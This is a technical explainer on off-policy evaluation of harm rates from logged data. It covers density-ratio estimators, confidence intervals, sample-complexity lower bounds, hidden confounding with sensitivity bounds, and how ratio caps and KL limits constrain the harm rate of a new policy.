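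$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big].$$

This needs only a sample of starting states and the actions the target policy would choose in them, which a computer can generate. The analyst can search for ν instead of x, and the behaviour policy does not appear in the problem.

The first average is hard to estimate because it now contains the square of an expectation over next states, and the logs usually contain only one next state for each situation. Squaring that single observation would count random variation in the next state as error. Nachum and colleagues use the identity ½x² = max over ζ of (ζx − ½ζ²), which removes the square but adds a second function ζ to the search, so the result is again a min-max problem. At the solution, ζ is the density ratio.

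Their error bound has three parts: how poorly the chosen function classes fit the true solution, how far the search ends from the best available answer, and sampling error. Only the sampling error is guaranteed to shrink with more logged data.

### Where the logs are thin

A density ratio is infinite where the target policy does something the behaviour policy never does. Suppose the controller has a "turbo" setting that the target policy uses in 1% of steps. If the behaviour policy never used it, no weighting of the logs can estimate the harm it causes. If the behaviour policy used it once in 100,000 steps, the ratio is 1,000, and two million logged steps contain about 20 uses. Even if none of those uses caused a fault, they would rule out only fault rates above about 14% per use. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026), which applies density ratios to tests of AI agents, warns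 of the same imprecision when the audited agent often does things that its logs rarely contain.

Some methods set the ratio to zero where there is no data. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) does this to keep a learned policy from going beyond the dataset. In an estimate of harm, however, a ratio of zero means that anything the target policy does where there is no data is counted as harmless.

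Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, take a safer approach by counting only what the target policy does before it first leaves the region the logs cover. If safe steps earn positive scores and no score is negative, stopping early can only lower the total, so the result is a lower bound on the policy's true value. The total remaining weight is also a rough measure of how much of the target policy's behaviour the logs cover. A classifier trained on the same logs determines which situations count as covered, so the bound's reliability depends on how accurate that classifier is.

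### Wrong ratios that pass the test

A wrong ratio can look balanced if the class F contains too few test functions. In the controller example, suppose an analyst uses only the constant function f = 1. Every candidate ratio then passes, because steps out of all the states together must equal steps into them. With a ratio of 1 in both states, the analyst would estimate that the target policy picks "fast" twice in a row in 30% of steps, but the true figure is 36%. A test function equal to 1 after a "fast" choice and 0 otherwise would rule out this ratio.

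Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the final estimate equals the imbalance for the target policy's value function. For harm scores, this function gives the expected future harm from each state, relative to the long-run average. In the example, the imbalance is 0.06, the gap between 36% and 30%. If F contains the value function, then, sampling error aside, the error is no larger than the worst imbalance over F. But the value function depends on how harm arises under the target policy, which the analyst doesn't know. Making F very large doesn't solve this, because a flexible enough test function will pick up imbalances that are only random noise.

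Even with good test functions, the class of ratios being searched may not contain the true ratio. Suppose the analyst caps state ratios at 1.1 to keep the weights stable. The true ratio after a "fast" choice is 1.2, but the best available ratio is 1.1, so the estimate is 33% however many logs there are. The imbalance never falls to zero, but the analyst may miss this warning sign in a large problem, where sampling noise and an incomplete search also leave some imbalance.

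### When the search fails

Min-max problems can be hard to solve even when the right answer is available. DualDICE becomes unstable as γ approaches 1, and a successor, GenDICE, was meant to fix this. *GradientDICE* (Zhang, Liu and Whiteson, 2020) made two criticisms of GenDICE.

The first concerns what GenDICE minimises, which is a measure of imbalance based on a divergence, a type of distance between two probability distributions. During the search, the candidate ratios need not correspond to proper probability distributions. Some divergences can then be negative, so the true ratio may no longer give the smallest value. GenDICE recommends a divergence that avoids this, but only if the ratios stay positive.

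The other criticism concerns how GenDICE keeps its estimated ratios positive, for example by squaring the model's output. Squaring can destroy the bowl-like shape that ensures the search will reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues show this in a problem with one state and two actions, where both policies choose each action half the time, so the true ratios are 1. The problem has a point where both estimated ratios and all the gradients are 0, so a search that reaches it stops there.

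GradientDICE replaces the divergence with a squared error that doesn't require positive ratios. It provably converges when the functions are linear in a fixed set of features, but the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

### What the state leaves out

All these methods assume that the next state and the harm depend only on the current state and action. Episode weights don't need this assumption, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill point out in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2020).

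The estimate can be far too low in the original example, where the machine overheats after at least 40 "fast" choices out of 50. Suppose the logs mark overheating at the last step and the state still records only the previous action. No step has a weight above 1.44, so even with unlimited logs the estimated rate is at most 1.44 times the behaviour policy's. That is about one episode in 58,000, while the target policy's true rate is one in 455.

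Adding the number of "fast" choices so far to the state makes the estimate correct again. But the target policy reaches a count of 40 out of 50 about 158 times as often as the behaviour policy, and the density ratio now equals the episode weight, so the exponential loss of data returns. Density ratios save data to the extent that the future doesn't depend on the details of the past, so they are poorly suited to harms that build up slowly, such as wear, fatigue or drug resistance.

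### When the true ratio doesn't help

Even if the analyst knew the exact ratios, the estimate could be noisier than the one from episode weights. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill constructed a two-step problem in which the variance is 0.23 with episode weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with exact density ratios.

The estimate adds up weighted scores from different steps. Switching to density ratios can't increase the variance of any single weighted score, but it can increase the variance of the sum, which also depends on how the weighted scores are correlated. If a high weighted score at one step tends to come with a low one at another, the two partly cancel, and changing the weights can reduce this cancellation.

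This caution applies mainly to short problems. For long horizons, the same paper gives conditions under which the variance of the estimated total grows only with the square of the horizon, while the variance from episode weights grows exponentially. Under those conditions, the variance of the estimated average per step doesn't grow with the horizon.

### Regression instead of a min-max search

Several recent methods estimate density ratios by ordinary regression. *AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) again uses importance weights. For every logged visit to a state, it multiplies the action ratios up to that point and discounts the product by γᵗ. The average of these products over all visits to the state, times a known constant, estimates the state's density ratio. In large problems, a regression model predicts the average from the state. Che and colleagues prove that for a finite number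 of states the weighted averages are unbiased if the logs cover the target policy's states.

The method needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and the products can still become very large. In the controller example with γ = 0.99, the average square of the discounted product grows by about 2% per step and reaches about 46 after 200 steps. With γ = 0.95, it shrinks by about 6% per step. Averaging over many visits to a state reduces this noise, but for a state that occurs only once, any reduction must come from the regression's use of data from similar states. Che and colleagues report that the best settings for their method change substantially with γ, and they advise retuning it for each value.

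Van der Laan and Kallus's method, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE), avoids long products. It starts from a guess at the ratio and improves it in rounds. In each round, it weights the logged steps by the current ratio, moves each one to its logged next state, and draws an action from the target policy there. It mixes in starting states with probability 1−γ and fits a new ratio to the result. The true ratio is the one this procedure leaves unchanged.

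With unlimited data and a class that contains the true ratio, each round of FORE provably multiplies the KL divergence from the truth by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, the divergence falls to a hundredth of its initial value in about 460 rounds at most. FORE doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities or a class of test functions. Doing without test functions removes a substantial assumption, because a min-max method typically needs one that can expose each wrong ratio the search might propose. FORE still needs coverage and a class that contains the true ratio or something close to it.

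*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts ratios estimated by any method. It uses the balance equation to correct their sizes but keeps their order, so a situation with a higher ratio than another never ends up with a lower one. The correction therefore can't fix estimates that rank situations wrongly. The paper also says that density-ratio weighting can remain unstable despite recent advances.

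### From estimates to confidence intervals

Most of the confidence intervals in this area rely on value functions as well as density ratios, or instead of them. Let q(s,a) be the expected discounted total harm after taking action a in state s and following the target policy from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a)+\gamma\,q(s',a')\big],$$

and its average over starting states is the total that the analyst wants to bound.

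Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) check candidate value functions against the logs in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*. For the true value function, the two sides of the Bellman equation differ only by random noise, and a concentration inequality limits how large the combined difference could be by chance. The method keeps every candidate whose combined difference is within that limit and reports the highest and lowest total rewards they predict.

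The added assumption is that the true q belongs to a class of smooth functions whose size the analyst sets. This matters most when the logs record no harm. A value function of zero everywhere then fits perfectly, but so may functions that predict harm where there are no data, and the smoothness limit determines how much harm they can predict there. In the experiments, using fewer features made the intervals tighter, but Feng and colleagues warn that it also raises the risk of excluding the true function, so a narrow interval may reflect either good data or a class that is too small.

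Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, made these intervals about ten times tighter and showed that they need few assumptions about the data. The behaviour policy can be unknown, change over time and depend on earlier results. Each logged outcome only has to follow the environment's usual probabilities, given the state and action. However, nobody can say in advance how narrow the interval will be. If the logs consist of one transition repeated n times, for example, no valid interval can shrink to zero width. The guarantee also still requires the true q to be in the chosen class.

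*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) builds an interval around the density-ratio estimate. It considers every small change to the weights of the logged transitions, recalculates the policy's value for each, and reports the highest and lowest values. The standard version assumes independent transitions, a unique solution to the min-max problem, and features that can represent the value function. The interval's error probability approaches δ only as the logs grow. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, but found it could be too conservative and used the large-sample version in their experiments.

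Like the bootstrap, the large-sample version gives an interval from 0% to 0% if the logs contain no harm. In one test, on a simulated robot arm, Dai and colleagues took the "true" value to be the median estimate from many neural networks trained on the logged data. Any error those networks shared would not count against the interval, but the interval still contained this value less often than intended.

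Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, use both kinds of function at once. For any ratio w and value function q, they define

$$L(w,q)=\mathbb{E}\big[q(s_0,a_0)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w(s,a)\,\big(c+\gamma q(s',a')-q(s,a)\big)\big],$$

with w scaled to match a discounted total. If q is the true value function, the second term is zero for every w and L is the right answer. If w is the true ratio, the terms containing q cancel and L is again the right answer, for every q. Taking the highest and lowest values over one class, and then using the other class to tighten them, gives an interval that is valid if either class contains its true function. It is also tight if both do.

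This interval accounts for errors from badly chosen classes but not for sampling error. On small samples in a pole-balancing task, it often did not contain the true value. Bootstrapping corrected this in the tests, but without a finite-sample guarantee.

| Interval | Main assumptions it adds | What the logs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (2020) | The true value function is in a chosen class of smooth functions | A class is too small if none of its functions fits |
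| Feng and colleagues (2021) | The same, with almost any dependence between steps allowed | The same |
| Dai and colleagues | Independent transitions, a unique solution, features that can represent the value function, and enough data for the approximation | Some kinds of dependence between transitions |
| Jiang and Huang | The true value function or the true ratio is in its chosen class, and sampling error is negligible or handled separately | Which class is wrong, if the other is right |

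### Can the logs confirm the assumptions?

An analyst can partly check some assumptions. The analyst can list the actions that the target policy would take in logged states and see which of them the logs lack. Any missing action proves that coverage is incomplete. If no function in the chosen class comes close to satisfying the Bellman equation on the logs, the class is too small. If a model predicts outcomes better from the history and current state together than from the current state alone, the state leaves out relevant information.

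Passing these checks proves much less than failing them, because two value functions can agree on every logged transition and still disagree about situations missing from the logs. Jiang and Huang require one of their two classes to contain the truth. They call this requirement "unverifiable" and warn against taking such intervals at face value in applications. They also say that their work ignores unrecorded causes that influenced both the logged actions and the outcomes. They leave open whether any interval of this type could be valid when neither class contains the truth.

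Rare harms make the checks even weaker. In 10,000 harm-free logs of the 50-decision controller, earlier history adds no predictive power beyond the last action, an estimate of zero harm satisfies the Bellman equation exactly, and every action the target policy might take appears hundreds of thousands of times. An analyst who concluded that only two "fast" choices in a row could be dangerous would put the harm rate below 0.043% with 95% confidence, although the true rate is 0.22%.

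## What can no method recover from the logs?

No method can estimate the harm done in situations that the logs don't contain, or correct for an influence that nobody recorded, unless the analyst adds an assumption from outside the logs. Even when the logs cover every situation that matters, estimating harm over many decisions can take impossibly many records. These limits come from what the data contain, so they apply to every estimator.

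### Two worlds with the same logs

Suppose the behaviour policy enters a certain branch of its task once in 10,000 episodes on average, and the target policy enters it in 20% of episodes. For example, a delivery robot might almost never take the stairs until someone retrains it to save time. Suppose also that nothing outside this branch causes harm. The target policy's harm rate is then 0% if the branch is harmless, and 20% if every episode that enters it ends in harm.

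With 10,000 logged episodes, the chance that none of them enters the branch is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The logs then look the same in both worlds, so any calculation gives the same answer in both. A procedure that always certifies a harm rate below 20% from such logs would be wrong at least 37% of the time in the harmful world, so no 95% procedure can do this. A 95% procedure could certify at random on up to 14% of such occasions and keep its error rate within 5%, but a random certificate is no evidence about the branch. It must also refuse to certify the safe policy at least 32% of the time in the harmless world.

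Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) use the same argument in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* for a general problem with a small number of states. If a state makes up a share μ of the logged records, it takes 1/μ records on average to see it once, and until then nobody can tell whether it is good or bad.

More logs help in the robot example, but slowly. It takes about 30,000 episodes to bring the chance of no visit to the branch down to 5%, and one harmless visit proves little if the branch might be harmful only some of the time. Suppose the analyst already knows that everything outside the branch is safe and wants to show that the target policy's harm rate is below 1%. The analyst must then show that fewer than 5% of visits to the branch end in harm. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 60 harmless visits, or 600,000 logged episodes. Running the target policy itself would take only 300 harmless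 episodes, because it enters the branch 2,000 times as often as the logging policy does.

### Rare catastrophes and fixed rules

This is a serious problem for rare catastrophes, because policies with good safety records often got them by avoiding dangerous states. A careful driver's logs, for example, contain hardly any skids. The better the old policy was at avoiding dangerous states, the less anyone can learn from its logs about a new policy that enters those states.

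More logs don't help if the behaviour policy always assigns the same action to the same state, as a printed dosing chart does. If the target policy is also a fixed rule, the analyst can work out exactly how much is missing by checking whether it matches the logged action at every step of each episode.

Suppose the target policy would have acted as the old rule did in 80% of episodes, and none of those ended in harm. Sampling error aside, the target policy's harm rate could be anything from 0% to 20%, because the logs don't show what its actions would have led to in the remaining episodes. Certifying a harm rate of at most 0.1% without further assumptions would require the target policy to depart from the old rule in at most 0.1% of episodes.

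### Filling the gaps with a linear model

An analyst can try to fill the gaps in the logs by assuming that unrecorded situations resemble recorded ones. A common way is to describe each state and action by d numbers, called features, and assume that the value function (the expected total score from that point on) is a weighted sum of them. The analyst then estimates only the d weights and uses them to calculate the value of unrecorded situations from their features.

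Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that, for some problems, any method needs on the order of (d/2)ᵀ records to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy, where d is the number of known features and T is the horizon. This holds even when every policy's value function is exactly linear in those features and the logged features vary equally in all d directions, which is the best possible coverage. (Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is 1/d, the highest possible for features of length at most 1.)

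The construction is easiest to follow with eight features. Each step has four ordinary states, which appear in the logs, and one special state, which doesn't. The special state's features are half the sum of the ordinary states' features. If each ordinary state has value v, the special state must therefore have value (v + v + v + v)/2 = 2v.

From any ordinary state, one of the two actions leads to the special state of the next step. That action is worth as much as the special state it leads to, which is worth twice as much as the ordinary states at that step, so values double with every step back from the end.

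At the last step, each ordinary state gives a reward of +1 or −1, with an average of r. The target policy starts in the first special state, so its value is 2ᵀr. This value is 0 if r is 0 and 1 if r is 2⁻ᵀ, but the logs in the two cases differ only in the last reward. With 20 steps, 2⁻ᵀ is about one in a million, and distinguishing a coin with such a small bias from a fair one takes on the order of 4²⁰ tosses, or about a trillion.

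The usual method for such problems works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits the weights by least squares, using the values it has just estimated for the step after. Wang and colleagues point out that its estimates are right on average but have enormous variance. If the estimated average reward at the last step is wrong by e, the estimate for that step's special state is wrong by 2e, the one before it by 4e, and the first of the 20 by about a million times e.

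One-step problems avoid this difficulty because there is no earlier step to pass the error back to. With T = 1, least squares estimates the weights with a squared error of order d/n, so the number of records needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. This is usual in supervised learning, which may be why people expect linear models to work for multi-step problems too.

### When the logs cover every state

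Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) showed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that even good coverage of states isn't enough. The absence of the special states from the logs therefore doesn't explain the whole difficulty.

They measure coverage by concentrability. Let μ(s,a) be the frequency of a state and action in the logs. The concentrability coefficient is the smallest C for which

$$\Pr_{\pi'}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\;\le\;C\,\mu(s,a)$$

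holds for every policy π′, step t, state s and action a. A small C means that no policy can reach any situation much more often than it appears in the logs. In the robot example, the stairs alone make C at least 2,000.

In Foster and colleagues' construction, C is at most 16, there are two actions, and the analyst knows that the true value function is one of two candidates. Yet the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, even with a horizon of three.

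The construction can be read as a safety problem. The target policy's first action leads to a random state in a hidden subset of a huge number of intermediate states. Episodes that pass through this subset end either in a crash or safely. States outside the subset never lead to a crash, but they can lead to a third ending. The target policy never reaches that ending, and the logs don't record how bad it is. The logs consist of separate steps and contain every intermediate state equally often.

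| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a crash from a state in the subset | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third ending from a state outside it | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged steps from intermediate states that end in a crash | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged steps from intermediate states that reach the third ending | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Target policy's crash rate | 25% | 50% |

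The target policy crashes twice as often in the second world, but the overall proportions in the logs are the same in both. The value function doesn't identify the subset, because the harm of the third ending is set so that every intermediate state has the same expected harm. Some logged first steps show which states the target policy reaches, but this helps only if the same state appears in another record. If a state consists of 100 yes-or-no readings, there are about 10³⁰ possible states, and by Foster and colleagues' bound even 500 million records would not be enough to tell the worlds apart reliably.

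Real logs usually contain whole episodes, and an analyst who could follow episodes from the target policy's first action to the end would see the crash rate directly. Foster and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second construction, in which the logged steps come from policies that someone could run. The number of records needed then grows either with the number of states or exponentially with C or the effective horizon.

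Jia and colleagues proved that logging whole episodes doesn't solve the problem in general. Even if the target policy's value function is in a known class and C grows only polynomially with the horizon, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially. They explain that if each state appears at most once in the logs, an analyst has no basis for separating states to which every candidate function gives the same values. The analyst can at best merge those states, and coverage of the merged states can be exponentially worse than coverage of the original ones.

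### Which assumptions make estimation feasible?

With suitable coverage, any one of the following assumptions keeps the number of records needed from growing exponentially with the horizon or the number of states.

| Added assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Putting any candidate value function into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives another candidate |
| Small shifts between steps | In a linear model, the features that the target policy meets one step later stay close to the logged ones, so that errors hardly grow |
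| Stronger concentrability | No next state, after any state and action, is more than C times as likely as it is in the logs |
| A good class of density ratios | The class contains the true ratio and is not too large |
| Whole episodes and linear values | Every policy's value function is linear in known features, and the behaviour policy is known |

Completeness is the traditional choice, and it prevents errors from multiplying. But Foster and colleagues note that adding a single function to a class can destroy completeness, even though a larger class is normally more likely to contain the truth. An analyst who switches to a more flexible model may therefore lose the guarantee.

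The last row is the most recent. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) showed that whole episodes make it possible to learn a nearly optimal policy when every policy's value function is linear. That didn't settle how to evaluate a given policy, which is what a safety guarantee needs. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, solved that problem for the case where the behaviour policy is known. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their method needs

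$$n \approx \frac{C^5\,T^7\,d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to estimate the total score to within ε.

This grows far more slowly than an exponential when T is large, but it is still impractical. With C = 2, T = 10, d = 8 and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 16 trillion episodes. The formula gives a sufficient number of episodes, so the method might work with far fewer, but that possibility can't support a guarantee.

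### When the reason for an action was not recorded

All the results so far assume that the records contain everything the behaviour policy based its actions on. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, argue that this is almost always false when people made the decisions. Clinicians look at patients and talk to them, and much of what they learn never reaches the electronic record. An unrecorded factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome is a hidden confounder.

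Suppose a clinician sees 2,000 patients whose records are identical. Half look robust and half look frail, but nobody writes this down. The clinician gives a risky drug to 90% of the robust patients and 10% of the frail ones. The drug raises the rate of harm in both groups.

| Condition (not recorded) | Treated | Harmed | Untreated | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 900 | 36 (4%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
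| Frail | 100 | 30 (30%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| All patients, as recorded | 1,000 | 66 (6.6%) | 1,000 | 182 (18.2%) |

In the records, the drug seems to cut harm by almost two-thirds. Half of the patients received it, so importance sampling gives every treated patient a weight of 2 and estimates that treating everyone would harm 6.6% of patients. In fact it would harm 17%, compared with 11% if nobody got the drug. More records would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. With the clinician's true probabilities, the weights would be 1/0.9 for robust patients and 1/0.1 for frail ones, and the estimate would be correct.

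*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes an observational study in which hormone replacement therapy seemed to reduce coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the parallel clinical trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because heart disease had become dangerously frequent among the women who received it.

Kallus and Zhou stress that no test on the records can rule out hidden confounding. A drug that protects people can produce the same records as a harmful drug that the clinician gives to patients who were going to do well anyway. Even with infinitely many records, we could not tell the two cases apart.

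### Bounds that assume a strength of confounding

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with a limit on how strong it can be. One common version, the marginal sensitivity model, compares the odds of an action given everything the decision-maker knew with the odds given the records alone. It assumes that the two differ by at most a factor Γ:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{p(a|x,u)\,/\,\big(1-p(a|x,u)\big)}{p(a|x)\,/\,\big(1-p(a|x)\big)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

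Here x is what the records contain and u is what they leave out. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In the clinician example, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1 given the records alone, but 9 to 1 for robust patients and 1 to 9 for frail ones, so the true Γ is 9.

A treated patient's correct weight is 2 if there is no confounding, but it could be as high as 1 + Γ if there is. In the worst case, all 66 treated patients who came to harm have that higher weight, so the harm rate from treating everyone is at most 66(1 + Γ)/2,000. This is 9.9% for Γ = 2, 13.2% for Γ = 3 and 33% for Γ = 9, ignoring sampling error.

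The true rate is 17%, so an analyst who assumed Γ = 3 would report a false limit. An analyst who set no limit on Γ could still say that the drug would harm at most 53.3% of patients, by supposing that it would have harmed every patient who didn't get it.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023) use this model to derive a guarantee for one-decision problems that holds with a finite number of records. It gives an upper limit on the loss of one new person and, like Jin and Egami's guarantee, holds only on average over the data. Γ also has to cover errors in the estimated action probabilities. In a simulation with a true Γ of 2, the limits were valid when the assumed Γ was 2 or 3, but not when it was 1. The limits for Γ = 3 were conservative, even with four times as much data.

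They also used survey data on 1,107 people to study seafood and mercury. Women who eat a lot of seafood would have an average blood mercury of about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below a guideline of 8. But even assuming no hidden confounding, the method could certify only that about 80% of women on this diet would stay below the guideline. With Γ = 3, the figure fell to about 50%. For a diet with little seafood, it was about 95% throughout. The conclusion about high consumption therefore depends heavily on how much confounding the analyst allows, while the one about low consumption holds even with a good deal of it.

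*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to choose a policy instead of evaluating one. It picks the policy with the best worst-case result, but its guarantee is only approximate for a finite number of records.

### Confounding at every decision

Even mild confounding can make a bound useless when there are many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions have no effect. Half of the patients will recover and half won't. At each decision, the clinician gives a drug with probability 59% to patients who will recover and 41% to those who won't, which corresponds to Γ = 2 in their model. After ten decisions, patients who will recover are 32 times as likely as the others to have received the drug every time. Importance sampling would therefore estimate that 97% of patients recover under a policy of always giving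 the drug, when the true rate is 50%.

Their remedy is to assume that confounding affects only one known decision. In sepsis, for example, a doctor might choose the first treatment partly on unrecorded signs, while later decisions follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. They tested this on a sepsis simulator with at most five decisions, comparing a policy that starts with antibiotics to one that doesn't. The true Γ was 5, and their bounds showed that starting with antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. Simply scaling the importance weights by Γ gave bounds that stopped being informative at Γ = 1.75.

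Values of Γ from different papers aren't always comparable. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds of treatment for two patients with the same records, so by their definition the clinician who treats 90% of robust patients and 10% of frail ones has a Γ of 81, not 9. Their method also estimates its bounds from data, and they prove only that the estimates become accurate as the data grow.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) allows confounding at every decision by combining a sensitivity model with density ratios. Its bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is possible given the data and the assumptions. But the method assumes that past actions don't influence the hidden factor. The factor can be fixed, like a patient's income, or vary independently from step to step, but it can't be an unrecorded illness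 that gets worse under the wrong treatment. Kallus and Zhou warn that without this restriction the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative".

Other methods avoid Γ by assuming more about the hidden factor. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes intervals that rely on proxies (recorded variables that carry information about the hidden factor) or on conditions like those for an instrument. An instrument, such as which doctor is on duty, affects which treatment a patient gets but has no other effect on the outcome. The survey recommends trusting an estimate when the range from a sensitivity analysis is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. Trusting a narrow range is reasonable only if Γ is large enough, since choosing too small a Γ can also make the range narrow. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the people who made the decisions how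 large Γ could be.

### Are the worst cases typical?

Mathematicians designed the special states and hidden subsets to be as difficult as possible, so a method that fails on them might still do well on every real hospital or robot. A worst-case lower bound doesn't contradict this. But a guarantee with δ = 5% has to hold in whichever environment the policy is used, so anyone who sets the difficult cases aside needs evidence that they don't occur in practice.

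For the linear model, the logs provide some of that evidence. An analyst can estimate how much errors can grow at each step by comparing the features of the logged situations with those that the target policy would meet one step later. In the example with eight features, the estimate would be that squared error can grow by a factor of at least 4 at every step, which is a clear warning. If the product of these factors over the whole episode is small, Wang and colleagues' upper bound shows that least squares works. An analyst still can't confirm from the logs that the model is linear in situations they don't contain.

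The logs offer no such check for a branch that nobody has visited. An engineer may have good reason to think the robot can manage stairs, perhaps from its design or tests of similar machines. The guarantee then depends on that reason, which the engineer should state as an assumption.

A track record could also support the reply. If a method's upper limits were correct in 59 out of 59 earlier deployments, an analyst could rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence. However, those deployments would have to be a fair sample of the kind of problem the method faces next. Someone would also have had to run each policy long enough to learn its true harm rate. For a tolerance of 0.1%, that means at least 3,000 clean episodes per policy, or 177,000 in all.

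The reply is weakest for hidden confounding, because doctors have good reasons to treat patients differently according to how ill they look. The hormone study's result pointed in the wrong direction without any adversary. Finding out whether an assumed Γ is large enough requires randomising some of the treatments or starting to record what the doctors see.

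## How far may a new policy move from a safe one before the guarantee is lost?

That depends on how we measure the move. If no course of action is more than β times as likely under the new policy as under one known to be safe, the harm rate can rise at most β-fold, so a rare harm stays fairly rare. Most training methods instead limit an average difference between the two policies, which can stay small even when a rare harm becomes common.

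Staying close to a safe policy also eases the problem of missing data, because a policy that changes little mostly encounters situations that the logs contain. But such a policy can't improve much, so several methods estimate how much change a given set of logs can justify.

### Ratio caps and average distances

Take a single decision, and let b be the safe policy. A ratio cap requires π(a|s) ≤ β·b(a|s) for every action in every state. The new policy's harm rate then satisfies

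$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_s\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,h(s,a)\;\le\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\sum_a b(a|s)\,h(s,a)=\beta R(b).$$

With β = 10, a harm rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 100,000. The bound holds for all policies within the cap at once, so the policy can be chosen by any method, including one that uses the same logs. It needs no separate coverage condition, because a policy within the cap never takes an action that b never takes.

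Many methods limit the KL divergence instead, which is the average of ln(π/b) over the new policy's actions. Suppose the limit is 1 nat (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Let p be the harm rate under b and q the harm rate under π. Sorting outcomes into harmful and harmless can't increase the divergence, so q must satisfy

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;1.$$

If the safe policy takes a harmful action in one in a million decisions, a KL limit of 1 nat lets the new policy do so in up to about 9.5% of decisions. At that limit, harmful actions are about 95,000 times as likely as before, and all others are about a tenth less likely. Harmful actions add about 1.09 nats to the divergence, and the others subtract about 0.09. The harmful actions add so little because the divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, which is about 11.5, over all the new policy's decisions,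 and only 9.5% of those are harmful. Keeping the harm rate below one in 100,000 would require a KL limit of about 0.000014 nats.

| Limit on a single decision | Highest possible harm rate, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|
| No action more than 10 times as likely | 0.001% |
| KL divergence of 0.01 nats, averaged over the new policy's actions | 0.16% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat, averaged over the new policy's actions | 9.5% |
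| KL divergence of 0.01 nats, averaged over the old policy's actions | 1.0% |
| KL divergence of 1 nat, averaged over the old policy's actions | 63% |

Averaging over the old policy's actions is more lenient because the old policy almost never takes the harmful action, so a large change in that action's probability hardly affects the average.

A ratio cap of 10 also limits the KL divergence to ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. It can therefore allow more overall change than a 1-nat KL limit while controlling rare harms far better. The cap gives no useful bound on common harms, since ten times a harm rate of 20% is more than 100%. It also limits good actions that the old policy rarely took, so an action with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 10%.

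### Caps over many decisions

Even if each decision may change only slightly, the changes compound over an episode. If every action may become 1% more likely at each step, a sequence of 1,000 actions can become 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. A harm rate of one in a million episodes could then rise to 2.1%. To keep the whole episode within a factor of 10, each action could become only about 0.23% more likely per step, which leaves almost no room for change.

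The controller that picks "fast" 60% of the time instead of 50% would waste less with a running budget. It could multiply the ratios of its choices so far, and go back to 50% whenever another "fast" would take the product above 10. No episode would then be more than 10 times as likely as under the behaviour policy. If 10,000 logged episodes contain no overheating, the limit on the overheating rate is 0.03% for the behaviour policy, at most 0.3% for the restricted controller, and about 2.0% for the unrestricted one.

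KL divergences add up across steps instead of multiplying, but they can still give a weak guarantee. Over 50 decisions, the unrestricted controller's divergence is about 1 nat. An analyst who knew only this and the behaviour policy's overheating rate of one in 84,000 could rule out only rates above about 12%, although the controller's true rate is 0.22%.

### What common training limits guarantee

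In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share m of a new policy into the old one. The expected gain grows in proportion to m, while the error from visiting different states grows with m², so a small enough m guarantees an improvement in average performance. Over T steps, the chance of ever following the new policy is at most mT, so the harm rate can rise by no more than mT. With 1,000 steps and m = 0.01%, the rise could be up to 10 percentage points.

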